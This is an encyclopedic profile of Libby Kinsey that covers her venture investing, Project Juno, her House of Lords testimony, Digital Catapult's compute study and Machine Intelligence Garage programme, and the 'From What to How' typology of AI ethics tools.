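# Libby Kinsey: machine learning, venture investing and AI ethics at Digital Catapult

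## Mathematics, technology investing and Project Juno

Libby Kinsey is a British mathematician, technology investor and machine-learning specialist. She invested in young technology companies for about ten years, went back to university to study machine learning, and co-founded Project Juno, a London-based group that connected European AI start-ups with investors, academics and companies. She later worked at Digital Catapult, a UK government-backed centre that helps businesses adopt advanced digital technology, and co-wrote several papers on how developers can put AI ethics principles into practice. In April 2021 she moved to Ocado Technology, a division of the online grocer, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Libby Kinsey takes on data science role at Ocado Technology* (2021).

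Machine learning means building software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. To catch spam, a programmer could write a list of suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of messages labeled as spam or not spam, and the software adjusts itself until its predictions mostly match the labels.

Venture capital is investment in young companies in exchange for shares. A venture fund raises money from outside investors, called limited partners, and spreads it across several start-ups. Most start-ups fail, and investors usually get their money back only if another company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange, as the risk notice under *From ‘Picks & Shovels’ to ‘Search & Discovery’*, a short post by the British investment firm Oxford Capital, points out. Investors call such a sale or listing an exit, and the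 pressure to reach one explains much of what Kinsey later told Parliament.

### A decade at Nesta

Kinsey earned an MSci, an integrated master's degree, in mathematics at Imperial College London. She began her career at Intellect, the trade association for Britain's high-tech industry. A Nesta staff page and a 2018 PAPIs Europe conference biography, each titled *Libby Kinsey*, give both facts in almost identical wording, so the two sources are probably not independent.

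Her next employer was almost certainly Nesta, whose initials originally stood for National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts. CogX's *Libby Kinsey*, another speaker biography, mentions ten years of investing in UK technology start-ups for "a national VC fund", which it does not name. In October 2017 Kinsey told a House of Lords committee that she had spent ten years "doing technology investing for NESTA", according to the UK Parliament's transcript. Nesta is an innovation foundation funded by its endowment, at no cost to the taxpayer, according to its entry at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. It runs research and practical programmes and also invests in early-stage companies.

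Kinsey was an investment manager at Nesta, working mainly through its Venture Fund. Nesta lists five of her direct investments: Meciria, Skimlinks, Playmob, eoSemi and Gnodal. It doesn't give the amounts or results, so the list isn't enough to judge how good an investor she was. Her field ranged from networking and cloud computing to e-commerce, social media and gaming. She also managed Nesta's relationships with some of the incubators, accelerators and other early-stage funds it supported.

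Start-ups were not yet using AI as a label. According to the PAPIs Europe biography, several of Kinsey's earlier companies, in pattern recognition, signal processing and prediction, "would probably market themselves as machine learning companies now". The same biography mentions 12 years of working with start-ups, while others mention ten years of investing. The two extra years may be the time at Intellect, though no biography says so.

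The change of direction began in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in a well-known image-recognition contest. Kinsey decided then to place a long-term personal bet on AI, according to Nesta's longer profile, also titled *Libby Kinsey*. She described herself as "fearful" at the start, but was persuaded by meeting an older woman at a Women in Data event who had changed careers in her fifties. Neither woman found the switch easy. Several employers with young male staff had told the older woman she was not a good cultural fit, and Kinsey herself ended up consulting. Kinsey told Nesta that computing needed an image overhaul, and cited the lack of period tracking in Apple's Health app at launch as the kind of omission that more women on a team might have caught.

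Kinsey studied machine learning at UCL, where she made the Dean's List. She probably graduated in 2015, although Nesta gives the year as 2014. According to her LinkedIn profile, as quoted by Retail Technology Innovation Hub, she took time out of venture capital "in 2014-15" to do the degree, and a biography from late 2015 describes the course as just completed.

### Where a start-up could still win

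That late-2015 biography accompanies an essay in which Kinsey tried to identify areas that big corporations did not already dominate. KDnuggets, a data-science site, reposted it in June 2016 as Kinsey's *Where are the Opportunities for Machine Learning Startups?*, but the text is about six months older. Kinsey treats IBM's purchase of the Weather Channel's data and the hacking of the telecoms company TalkTalk as recent news, and both date from October 2015. She describes the software company Atlassian as "readying itself to float", which it did that December. She also expects to be at NIPS, the field's big December conference, "next week", and the KDnuggets editor had to add a correction to that line.

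The longest part concerns "pick and shovel" plays. In the California Gold Rush, the people who sold tools made a lot of money, while the prospectors who bought them had mixed luck. Such businesses appeal to investors because a toolmaker gets paid whoever strikes gold. For Kinsey, the picks and shovels of machine learning were chips, data and, "arguably", algorithms.

She had reason to be cautious about algorithms, since their inventors mostly gave them away. One exception she found was an Oxford University patent application for Feedback Alignment, and she wondered how Oxford meant to make money from it. Feedback Alignment is an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. A start-up could instead sell ease of use. MetaMind, for example, offered to apply deep learning (machine learning with many-layered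 neural networks) to a customer's own data.

Kinsey saw opportunities in data that was hard to collect or label, such as Affectiva's database of facial reactions, or genomes and medical images, where she warned of "knotty privacy issues". Data looked like a worse bet at first because large companies already had so much of it and could buy more, as IBM had just done when it paid $1.5 billion for weather data. But Kinsey argued that these companies had gone for data that was easy to gather, such as social media and shopping records.

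Researchers were training their models on graphics processors, chips originally designed to draw images on screens. Kinsey had used one for what she called a "very pedestrian" purpose, detecting bat calls in audio recordings. Her illustration pairs a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment, with the predictions of a convolutional network, a neural network that scans an image for small recurring patterns. She argued that the next big gain would come from processors designed for machine learning from the start, and named four companies working on them, including the British firm Graphcore, which had not yet launched publicly.

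The technical part of that forecast has held up well. Google revealed its own machine-learning processor in May 2016, and Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, has built circuits for neural networks into its chips since 2017. The commercial part is less clear, because someone who backed the idea in 2015 would have been right about the hardware but could still have picked the wrong company. Graphcore raised £23 million in 2017, according to VC Cafe's *The UK AI Startups That Raised Funding in 2017 (so far)* (2017), but Nvidia kept most of the market and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024.

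Kinsey chose five other areas, starting with emotion, which she thought too few start-ups were working on. Software would have to recognise feelings from faces or voices, which companies were already selling for market research, and then respond naturally. She thought machine learning suited the job because emotional experience is subjective and varies from person to person. She liked the idea of cheap toys that respond to a child as Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, responds to patients. Until toys could process voices on their own hardware, this would avoid the privacy problem of talking dolls like Hello Barbie, which sent children's speech to remote servers. She also listed personalised education as a use, but since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

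In the essay, Kinsey declined to speculate about mass redundancy in the professions and looked for tools that would take over the dull parts of a job. Her main example was Ravn Systems, whose software reviewed legal documents. AI Business' *Project Juno Releases Comprehensive European AI Landscape* (2016) noted that the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner had installed the software in September 2015. The essay gives examples of what the tools did but no evidence about what happened to the people who had previously done the work. Kinsey later expressed a similar view as an adviser to Iprova, a company that uses AI to help clients come up with inventions, when she told the magazine Cambridge Catalyst that machine learning could "transform roles, rather than replace them".

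Kinsey wrote short entries on healthcare and cyber security. The healthcare entry covered using data to choose better drug targets and to support diagnosis. In the cyber security entry, she counted $282 million of venture money in one company, Lookout, and admitted she found it hard to tell the competing start-ups apart.

The essay's best guess is in its section on search. Kinsey wanted search engines that could cope with vague, personal questions, such as one about a half-remembered film with a German actor and a punky soundtrack. She added that relevance surely includes trustworthiness, so somebody ought to be verifying or scoring the claims made on social media and news sites, and asked, "Is anyone doing this?" Factmata, founded about a year later in January 2017, set out to score and verify online content automatically. VC Cafe reported that it had raised £0.56 million from backers including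 the American investors Mark Cuban and Mark Pincus. VC Cafe also listed a £4 million round for Cortexica, one of Kinsey's image-search examples. These funding rounds show that other investors agreed with her, but not that the products worked.

### Project Juno

In 2016 Kinsey turned from writing about such companies to promoting them. Decision Marketing's *Ocado appoints Libby Kinsey as head of data science* dates the founding of Project Juno to that year. AI Business printed the group's description of itself as "at the intersection between machine intelligence (MI), startups and capital". Its team came from the UK, Germany and France and had backgrounds in universities, start-ups and venture capital. Kinsey is the only founder named in the published accounts. Laure Andrieux is listed as the press contact, with no indication of whether she was also a founder.

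Juno's main public product was a map of European AI companies, released on 20 September 2016. It sorted them into nine categories. "Fundamentals" covered companies doing research on AI itself, "Autonomous Systems" included the driverless-car developer Five.AI, and "Human Machine Interaction" included Gluru, a maker of digital assistants. The biggest was "Industries", a catch-all that Juno said would have been ten times larger with more space. Two more categories seem to have been "Picks & Shovels" and "Search & Discovery", which appear in the title of Oxford Capital's post about the map. Both sound like headings from Kinsey's essay, and the map seems partly to apply the essay's way of sorting companies to Europe.

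Juno's map showed which AI companies existed and what they worked on, but not whether they were any good, so it could not have "proved" Europe to be a breeding ground for them, as AI Business announced. It could save an investor time, and Oxford Capital used it that way. An Oxford Capital author who was about to spend two days at a London conference on deep learning hoped to talk to a number of the companies on Juno's list. Juno followed the map with a showcase on 18 October 2016.

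It is unclear how Juno covered its costs. Kinsey was working as a machine-learning consultant at the time, but she mentioned this to the Lords as a separate occupation, and no published account describes a consultancy service sold under Juno's name. It is also unclear when Juno ended. Kinsey spoke of it in the present tense in October 2017, and PAPIs Europe still billed her as its co-founder in 2018. Nesta's longer profile lists her as both head of technology at Digital Catapult and co-founder of "Project Uno", evidently a misprint. Juno therefore came before her known work at Digital Catapult, and she held both titles for a time.

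### Evidence to the House of Lords

On 24 October 2017 Kinsey spoke for Project Juno before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was examining the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. She appeared with two investors: David Kelnar of MMC Ventures and Eileen Burbidge of Passion Capital, who also chaired the government-funded Tech City UK. The UK Parliament's transcript is the fullest record of Kinsey's own opinions on policy, as distinct from those she later shared with co-authors.

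Asked about opportunities and risks, Kinsey said AI might transform government, healthcare, education and care, and that her big worry was that Britain would "squander the advantages" it had. Those advantages were expertise in universities and industry, nearby markets, investors and, "at the moment", talent. Start-ups were already telling her that uncertainty over Brexit was affecting hiring. She wanted the state to direct public computing power towards start-ups, help them use public data, and make sure the value of that data stayed in the UK. A government-commissioned review co-led by the computer scientist Wendy Hall had just addressed some of these issues. Kinsey approved of its proposals on data and industry-backed master's degrees, then asked whether it covered finance or the UK acting as an investor. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, did not recall much on the subject.

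The sharpest disagreement was over whether the UK should do more to stop foreign corporations from buying its AI start-ups. Kinsey said AI was strategically important to nations, so it was important to understand why founders sold so early. In an explanation she called "a bit hand-wavy", she said European investors tended to have smaller funds and less appetite for risk than American ones. Many also had short track records and wanted an exit to add to them. Founders were often earning less than they could elsewhere, which made a sale tempting. To grow, a company also needed expensive staff, very large datasets and a lot of compute (the processing power that trains and runs machine-learning models), all of which a big foreign buyer had. She proposed making these resources easier to get in the UK and building up significant funds of patient capital, money whose owners can wait many years for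 a return.

Burbidge disagreed with the premise, saying that UK investors had plenty of appetite at every stage and that "in this sector there is not a scale-up gap at all". She thought AI deserved no more protection than energy or water, where foreign owners already held large stakes. Kelnar thought that blocking sales would do far more harm than good, because sales reward founders and return money and experienced people to the next generation of companies. Kinsey had earlier given some evidence for this when she said that the DeepMind, VocalIQ and Magic Pony teams had stayed in Britain after foreign buyers took over, and that some of their engineers were leaving to start companies. She did not ask for a ban on takeovers, so the dispute was about whether growing companies could find enough money in Britain. Burbidge and Kelnar knew their own deals well, but both ran funds that benefit when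 buyers are eager. When Viscount Ridley asked whether anyone would have been comfortable with a Russian company buying DeepMind, Burbidge replied that the risk was much like that of foreign-owned infrastructure, and Kinsey said she had no better answer.

Later events tend to support Kinsey's argument. In February 2025 another Lords committee warned, in UK Parliament's *UK risks becoming an incubator economy*, that British start-ups were developing new products and then selling out or moving abroad. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, summed up the pattern as "UK begins, other countries cash-in". This doesn't show, however, that Kinsey was right about why founders sell.

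Kinsey saw a conflict between the incentives of academics, who advance by publishing and being cited, and those of companies, which often want confidentiality agreements. She suggested a university that would combine vocational teaching, a supply of master's students and research aimed at industry. An existing university could do this in principle, she said, but the incentives would probably make it hard.

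Lord Swinfen then asked whether investors had a duty to see that AI developed ethically. Burbidge said that strictly they did not, since their first obligation was to their own investors' returns. Kelnar listed things a responsible fund could do, from screening founders to monitoring how companies handled risk. Kinsey argued that the only way to require ethical investing was for limited partners, who supply the funds' money, to demand it and to favour fund managers who put it first. She also doubted that AI was a special case and asked whether investors in financial technology ought to face the same requirement. Her answer leaves open why limited partners would demand ethical investing if it lowered their returns.

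She pointed to start-ups that let people control who used their personal data and withdraw consent, and to others that encrypted or anonymised it. Some planned to let people earn money from their data. She acknowledged that machine-learning products become less accurate as people withhold more data, so she said people should know both what their data is for and what they lose by withholding it. So far, she said, there had been a "wholesale transference of our data without any informed consent at all".

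For her one recommendation, Kinsey asked for talent and finance. The finance would replace the money British venture funds stood to lose from the EU's European Investment Fund, and perhaps create larger, "more ethical" patient funds. She also wanted public data and computing power to help start-ups reach a commercially proven product. The House of Lords committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), recommended a growth fund for smaller British AI companies, more visas for people with AI skills, and fairer access to data. Many witnesses had asked for such measures, so there is little basis for crediting Kinsey with any of them. The recommendations in the report's summary don't include computing power for start-ups. By the time the report came out, Digital Catapult had begun to supply some through its Machine Intelligence Garage programme, launched in December 2017, less than two months after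 Kinsey gave evidence.

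## Digital Catapult and the Machine Intelligence Garage

Digital Catapult is one of the Catapults, non-profit centres that Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, set up in the 2010s to help companies turn research into products. The Catapults get their money from Innovate UK core grants, competitive research grants, and fees from business. In 2018 Digital Catapult had centres in London, Brighton, Sunderland, Belfast and Bradford. Kinsey co-wrote the study behind its main AI programme, the Machine Intelligence Garage, which gave start-ups compute and expert help from January 2018 until 2023.

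### Kinsey's jobs there

Kinsey started at Digital Catapult as a consultant. The last page of its paper *Machines for Machine Intelligence* (2018) lists her as "Machine Learning Consultant", with a Project Juno email address. Her only co-author was Anat Elhalal, listed as head of technology and lead technologist for AI and machine learning. Elhalal still had both titles in June 2018.

Kinsey took on those titles later, moving from consultant to "maternity cover as Head of Technology and Lead Technologist", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub. Decision Marketing calls the appointment "interim". The wording doesn't make clear whether the lead technologist job was also temporary. Nesta introduces Kinsey as "Head of Tech" while CogX lists her as a consultant in the applied AI team, probably because their undated biographies describe different periods.

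Kinsey can therefore fairly be called a former AI lead at Digital Catapult, but not the head of the Garage. Marko Balabanovic, the chief technology officer, spoke for the programme at its launch. At some later point Robert Smith, a director of technology, oversaw the AI team, the Garage and the ethics committee, according to Digital Catapult's staff page *Robert Smith*. No published account gives Kinsey's day-to-day duties or the dates of her interim post. Her documented work is the compute study and the papers on AI ethics.

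Kinsey's affiliations in those papers may not match her dates of employment. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) lists her under Digital Catapult. So does *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021), although the journal received it seven weeks after she had started at Ocado Technology. Authors often give the institution where they did the work, so the later listing is weak evidence that she still had a job at Digital Catapult.

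The latest dated notice of Kinsey's job is from October 2021. Tommy Flowers Network's *Libby Kinsey, Ocado Technology on "Scaling Data Science"* (2021) announces a conference talk and says she formerly worked at Digital Catapult. According to the abstract, Ocado Technology already used data science in every part of its products and next had to get value from it with less effort.

### Why falling prices didn't solve the problem

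A start-up that can't afford its own processors can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, and rental prices had been falling for years. Wendy Hall, whose review Kinsey had discussed with the Lords, wrote in her foreword to the study that she and her co-reviewer were at first surprised to find compute among the biggest barriers to AI innovation.

Kinsey and Elhalal's explanation was that the amount of computation each model needed was rising much faster than the price was falling. They worked through the case of software that recognises what is in a photograph. During training, every picture goes forward through the neural network to produce a guess, and then a backward pass adjusts the network's internal weights. The authors assumed that the whole cycle takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as the forward pass alone. ResNet-50, a network from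 Microsoft, needs about 8 billion operations per picture for the forward pass, and its developers ran it through 1.28 million pictures 120 times:

3 × 8 billion × 1.28 million × 120 ≈ 3.7 billion billion operations

Training a model like this once was not very expensive. For a larger version, ResNet-152, the cheapest result on a public benchmark in December 2017 was $1,112 of rented cloud time. But developers train a model many times as they try different designs and settings or get new ideas or data. Twenty runs at that price would cost about $22,000. Google needed six days on 96 graphics processors, or nearly 14,000 processor-hours, to train a basic translation model, and later used more than 250,000 processor-hours to compare possible designs.

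In its publicity, Digital Catapult said that a single training run could cost "upwards of £10,000". That is roughly ten times the study's example, so it must refer to much larger models.

The cost of compute also came at a bad time, because a start-up has to pay for it before it can show that its product works, while it can put off many other costs until it has customers or investors. Cloud providers gave away credits, but typically only through selected venture funds and accelerators (short support programmes for start-ups), so a company without such backers could miss out.

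Some of the expense came from a lack of know-how. Tobias Rijken of the medical-imaging start-up Kheiron Medical described a training run that finishes in the middle of the night and needs a human to start the next one. The company then pays for an idle machine until somebody wakes up. Buying hardware was the alternative to renting, and 47 of the companies surveyed had done it. Some were happy with cheap gaming processors, which cloud providers usually didn't rent out. But owned machines could overheat or break, and they went out of date.

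### How solid the survey is

Kinsey and Elhalal collected 68 survey responses and held 13 in-depth interviews. In the survey, 60% of start-ups agreed or strongly agreed that they were "computation-constrained", meaning that the cost of compute or lack of access to it was slowing their progress. Another 22% disagreed and the rest were neutral. There was some evidence that very young companies felt the constraint more, as one would expect of companies with little cash.

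Digital Catapult told the press that it had surveyed "approximately 10%" of the UK's AI start-ups. But the study estimates that Britain had about 600 small and medium-sized AI companies, of which around 400 were start-ups. The 68 companies surveyed are 11% of the wider group and 17% of the start-ups. Digital Catapult seems to have used the wider group for its press figure, and so understated the survey's coverage.

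The way the authors found their respondents is a bigger problem. They promoted the survey through Digital Catapult's centres and on social media, and founders struggling to pay for compute had more reason than others to fill it in. Even if the 68 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points either way, which makes "more than half" likely but not certain. The breakdowns by technique are even less reliable. The finding that 78% of companies using symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules and facts) felt constrained is based on about 18 companies. Respondents also judged their own situation, and Digital Catapult was about to launch a programme that depended on the answer.

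The study shows that a fair number of British start-ups had this problem with compute, but not that it was their biggest problem, because the survey didn't rank barriers. *Machine Intelligence Garage* (2018), from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, nevertheless described it as the "main barrier to growth" that the research had identified. Asked what else they would like Digital Catapult to provide, 72% of respondents wanted public datasets and 62% wanted template contracts for sharing data.

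### Getting into the Garage

Digital Catapult opened applications to the Machine Intelligence Garage on 7 December 2017 to any company developing a product or service that used AI or machine learning (Digital Catapult, 2017). It planned a new call for applications every six weeks for three years. Innovate UK and the European Regional Development Fund paid for the programme, with up to £1,034,060 coming from the European fund.

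Staff judged applicants on the strength of their idea, their technical plan, whether they had the necessary data, whether they used data ethically, and how urgently they needed compute. By 2021 the programme took three cohorts a year and asked that companies be at an early stage and have already assessed the ethical impact of their product.

Successful companies then received computing power in several forms. Amazon and Google gave credits worth up to $100,000 for their cloud services, according to the trade publication DataIQ. Start-ups could also run experiments on Digital Catapult's own DGX-1 servers, which Nvidia built for deep learning, instead of renting any.

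Other partners supplied equipment that a small company would have had trouble getting near:

- EPCC opened its supercomputers to start-ups and offered its staff's expertise through open calls and workshops.
- The Hartree Centre, a publicly funded computing centre in north-west England, likewise provided supercomputing and technical support.
- Graphcore offered early access to its Intelligence Processing Unit, one of the purpose-built chips Kinsey had been watching since 2015.
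- Cray, the American supercomputer maker, joined in June 2018 and gave access to its Accel AI Lab. Feldman (2018), in *UK AI Startups Will Get Access to Cray Supercomputers*, listed several systems there, including one with eight high-end Nvidia processors in each unit.

This variety followed from the study, in which 65% of respondents said they wanted to try new hardware before renting or buying it. A start-up had to rewrite or adapt its software to use an unfamiliar chip, so free access was less useful without an engineer's help.

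The Garage therefore offered companies advice as well as computing power. They could attend workshops on subjects such as computer vision and software design, consult experts one to one, practise pitching, and meet investors. They also discussed the ethics of their products with members of a committee chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. One participant, Stephen Kinns of CatsAI, thought the vouchers were great but said "the real value was from insights and meaningful connections".

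### Two companies from 2018

Digital Catapult's *First cohort of artificial intelligence and machine learning startups accepted* (2018) lists the five members of the first cohort, which joined on 23 January 2018. Intellisense worked on making natural-resource industries more efficient, Predina on predicting vehicle risk, GTN on drug discovery and Cambridge Bio-Augmentation Systems on bionics. Bloomsbury AI made software that answered questions about written documents, and Facebook took over its team that July. Kinsey had discussed this kind of early sale to a large foreign company with the Lords nine months earlier.

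Digital Catapult never published what each of the five received. It gave a much fuller account of Humanising Autonomy, which joined an early cohort, possibly the first, in 2018. The company makes software that predicts what pedestrians will do, so that self-driving vehicles can react to them. The models needed very large datasets to learn how people's behaviour around traffic varies between cities.

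Humanising Autonomy used Google credits and the DGX-1 to train its models, and Digital Catapult's technical staff helped it use the machines efficiently. Digital Catapult says the company couldn't otherwise have afforded the Google technology, which is plausible for a company that hadn't yet hired anyone. A salary subsidy helped pay its first employee. Industry workshops then led to contacts in manufacturing, a market that Digital Catapult had suggested. The company later raised $5.3 million, but one case can't show whether it would have attracted the investors without this support.

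### Results, by the operator's own count

The main evidence on the programme as a whole is the *Machine Intelligence Garage Impact Report 2021* (2021), written by Digital Catapult, which ran the programme. By then, more than 100 start-ups had taken part in 12 cohorts and had raised over £52 million from public and private investors. About half had obtained their investment after finishing the programme. Digital Catapult didn't say how much of the remaining money companies had raised before joining.

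It also surveyed participants:

| Survey result | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Satisfied or very satisfied | 94% |
| Ethics a critical, consistent part of decisions | 76% |
| More employees | 67% |
| New or significantly improved products | 61% |
| Higher turnover | 52% |

The average company had created 2.5 jobs, and respondents gave the compute 4.2 out of 5 for its ability to open up new innovation.

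Digital Catapult didn't report how many companies answered, and it had no comparison group. The lack of a comparison group matters more, because the Garage picked companies that already had a plan, a capable team and usable data, and young companies like that often hire people and improve their products without help. Since entry was competitive, Digital Catapult could have compared applicants who narrowly missed out with those who narrowly got in. Without a comparison of this kind, the figures can't show how much the Garage contributed to participants' results.

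The programme's most concrete output is £7.2 million worth of compute. Most of it was probably cloud credits, since Digital Catapult valued the credits alone at over $10 million, or about £7.2 million at 2021 exchange rates. This figure is the credits' value to a customer, not what they cost Amazon or Google to provide. Both companies stood to gain, because a start-up that builds its product on one provider's cloud tends to stay there when the credits run out.

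### After the last cohort

The final cohort finished in 2023. In a recent case study of its own work, Digital Catapult counts 17 cohorts and over 150 start-ups, but repeats the figures of £52 million, £7.2 million and 2.5 jobs from the 2021 report. Those figures can't be right for both 100 companies and 150 unless the last five cohorts raised no money and used no compute, so it looks as though Digital Catapult didn't update them.

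Digital Catapult says it closed the Garage because the programme had "worked too well" and compute had become cheaper and easier for small businesses to get. By then, the harder task was putting AI to use. This explanation is partly convincing, since adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one. But the European fund that had helped pay for the Garage was also winding down in Britain after Brexit, which the case study doesn't mention. And in *Closing the compute and connectivity gap will pave the way*, Digital Catapult's chief executive, Susan Bowen (2025), still argued that insufficient compute was holding back small AI companies.

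The successor programme, BridgeAI, started with the potential customers for AI, in sectors such as construction, farming, transport and the creative industries, which have plenty of data but little AI expertise. Innovate UK funds it, and Digital Catapult delivers it with the Alan Turing Institute, the Hartree Centre and the standards body BSI. As part of the programme, Digital Catapult runs the High Growth AI Accelerator, which pairs start-ups with problems set by large organisations, including Nestlé and Transport for London.

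In one project, a start-up was building a model to categorise a media publisher's archive. The publisher first shared only enough data to test the idea, then shared more once the prototype existed. Since summer 2023 the accelerator has taken on 24 start-ups, helped produce 22 prototypes or first products, and helped participants secure £1.7 million. Digital Catapult has also turned to small firms that might use AI without building it, and wrote *AI adoption* (2025) about them with the National Innovation Centre for Data.

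### Iprova and the question of bias

While consulting for Digital Catapult, Kinsey also worked for what CogX calls "an AI start-up in Switzerland". This was probably Iprova, the invention company she advised, which started in Lausanne. Cambridge Catalyst's *Is AI biased?* describes Iprova as a Cambridge company, and it did have an office on the Cambridge Science Park. No biography of Kinsey identifies the Swiss start-up as Iprova.

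Iprova's software searched for recent advances in different fields and cross-referenced them. Its staff, called invention developers, looked for ideas that clients such as Philips and Panasonic could use. Kinsey told the magazine that a company's own inventors often become experts in one area and then find it difficult to look beyond it.

The interviewer also asked about bias, citing a Google system that had labelled black people as gorillas. Kinsey called bias "a really important problem" and said it came from generalising from too little data, or from wrongly applying data to all groups of users. She added that "we're all a bit biased" and that such cases expose problems in people as well as in software. She thought the industry was moving away from Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and that a lot of work was under way to establish good practice.

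Her definition fits the Google case well if the system had seen too few pictures of black people, but it fits other cases less well. A hiring system trained on complete and accurate records of a company's past decisions could still learn to reject women if managers had been rejecting them for years. More data of the same kind would only make the system better at copying the managers, so its developers would have to decide what outcome was fair before correcting it.

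## Sorting AI ethics tools by principle and stage of development

In the three years to 2019, governments, research groups and companies such as Google and IBM published more than 70 sets of AI ethics recommendations. Most described what AI should be like, but very few explained how to build AI that way.

Kinsey and three co-authors tried to help with the second part in *From What to How*, a preprint from May 2019. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a revised version that December. The lead author, Jessica Morley, was at the Oxford Internet Institute. The other two co-authors were Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who chaired the Machine Intelligence Garage's ethics committee, and Anat Elhalal, who had written the compute study with Kinsey. Digital Catapult funded the research.

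Morley and colleagues list Kinsey third of four authors and don't say who did what. Two of the paper's main ideas, the five principles and pro-ethical design, come from earlier work by Floridi. Kinsey may have supplied practical knowledge of start-ups, but nothing in the paper confirms this, so the paper's claims are credited here to all four authors jointly.

### Turning five principles into requirements

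The codes were more alike than one might expect from so many. Anna Jobin and two colleagues had reviewed 84 of them and found that no principle appeared in all, but five themes each appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. Morley and colleagues summarised the common ground in five principles. Four come from medical ethics, and the fifth is explicability, which means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it.

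They called this consensus "fragile" because the codes used terms differently and had no legal force, so a company could switch codes whenever that suited it. They also saw a risk of ethics washing, in which companies make misleading or superficial claims about their ethical conduct to look better than they are. In a survey the paper cites, 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for handling ethical questions.

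A word like "justice" is too vague to program, so the authors broke each principle into requirements, following the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI:

| Principle | Meaning | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | AI benefits people and the environment | Consult those affected; have a clear purpose; check energy use |
| Non-maleficence | AI is robust and secure | Resist attacks; protect personal data; have a fallback plan |
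| Autonomy | AI respects human values | Let users make informed decisions; keep human oversight |
| Justice | AI is fair | Avoid unfair bias; allow audits; offer redress |
| Explicability | People can understand AI and hold someone accountable | Document the data; explain decisions |

Autonomy has only two requirements, while non-maleficence and justice have seven each. The authors classified each tool by the requirement it met, so there were fewer ways for a tool to fall under autonomy. They acknowledge that the sorting can look ad hoc, since privacy comes under non-maleficence while "fundamental rights" come under beneficence. They left questions about the sorting to philosophers because they only wanted to know whether developers could meet the Commission's requirements with the tools available.

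### Speed bumps and speed cameras

*From What to How* favours tools based on pro-ethical design, which prompts developers to make and justify ethical choices without making the choices for them. A speed camera is an example, because it discourages speeding but a driver with a good enough reason can still speed and accept the fine. A speed bump, by contrast, slows every vehicle, including an ambulance on its way to an emergency.

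The comparison slightly overstates how well cameras work, since a fine matters much less to a rich driver than to a poor one. A tool that only prompts similarly has less effect on a company that has already decided what to do.

The paper explains how the prompting should work using the ideas of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that moral norms emerge when people with opposing views give their reasons and reconsider. An ethics tool can give a team something to discuss. For example, a "nutrition label" for a dataset describes what the data contains, so the team can debate whether to use the data before training a model on it.

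### Filling the grid

The paper's main product is a typology, a grid of 35 boxes that sorts AI ethics tools by five principles and seven stages of development. The stages come from the UK data protection regulator's work on auditing AI: business case, design, training data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring.

To fill them, the authors searched the academic database Scopus, the preprint server arXiv, the philosophy index PhilPapers and Google in February 2019, then checked weekly alerts until mid-July. They screened more than 1,000 results for relevance, actionability (whether developers could act on them) and generalisability (whether they applied across industries), which left 425 sources to review. The journal article, the revised preprint and a later workshop paper give the same figures.

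The 425 sources included theoretical work as well as tools, and some writing on Habermas's ideas was added after a peer reviewer suggested it. The typology itself drew on 106 references, according to *From ethical AI frameworks to tools* (Prem, 2023).

The search terms may have influenced the results. Three of the 15 terms used on Scopus, arXiv and Google were "privacy", "data protection" and "data minimisation", but none mentioned autonomy, which appeared only among the PhilPapers categories.

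*A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research*, a short version that Morley, Floridi and colleagues wrote for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019, shows how they placed individual tools. Researchers write "data statements", for example, to describe a collection of text as they assemble it and help others spot which groups of people it leaves out. Because these statements address bias and belong to the data stage, the typology lists them under justice and training data. It lists methods for auditing a live website for discrimination under justice and monitoring.

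The journal article gives one complete row, for non-maleficence:

1. Business case: seven principles of "privacy by design" tell a team to make privacy the default and to prevent problems instead of reacting to them.
2. Design: a privacy impact assessment takes the team step by step through the risks to personal data.
3. Training data: a program called DataMin cuts down the input so that only the data the software needs gets through.
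4. Building: an online tutorial, with code, shows how to train a deep learning model to resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the model.
5. Testing: a verification method checks that an autonomous system never deliberately chooses an option it has classed as unsafe.
6. Deployment: a toolkit from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, lists questions to ask before a public service adopts an automated system.
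7. Monitoring: a structured audit checks the system against common privacy principles, such as collecting data only for a stated purpose.

Every box in the row has at least one tool, but four of the seven tools deal with privacy, which is only one of the requirements under non-maleficence. None is designed to check a system's effects on people's mental health, which fall under another requirement. A self-driving car that wrongly classed a road as clear could pass the verification method's check and still hit someone. AI Now wrote its toolkit for policy and legal advocates, so a developer would have to adapt it. The row is only an illustration, but it shows that a developer could work through the grid and still miss a serious harm.

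### Three gaps

The first finding was that the tools clustered around explicability, especially at the testing stage. These tools are meant to explain the output of a model that has already been built. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. Almost all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages.

Morley and colleagues suggest two reasons why explicability attracts so many tools. Interpreting a model's output looks like a mathematical problem, so it attracts technical solutions. Explicability also seems to help with the other principles, because people can check a system they understand for bias or danger. Morley and colleagues accept the second reason only in part. They argue that the statistical tools don't give people much control over what a system infers about them. A proper explanation would also cover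 what the designers wanted the system to do and why they built it that way.

The size of the imbalance is hard to judge. According to a footnote in the journal version, the paper doesn't cover the "extremely rich" technical literature on fairness, partly because a decade of work wouldn't fit in one row of a table. Including it would have made the justice row much fuller.

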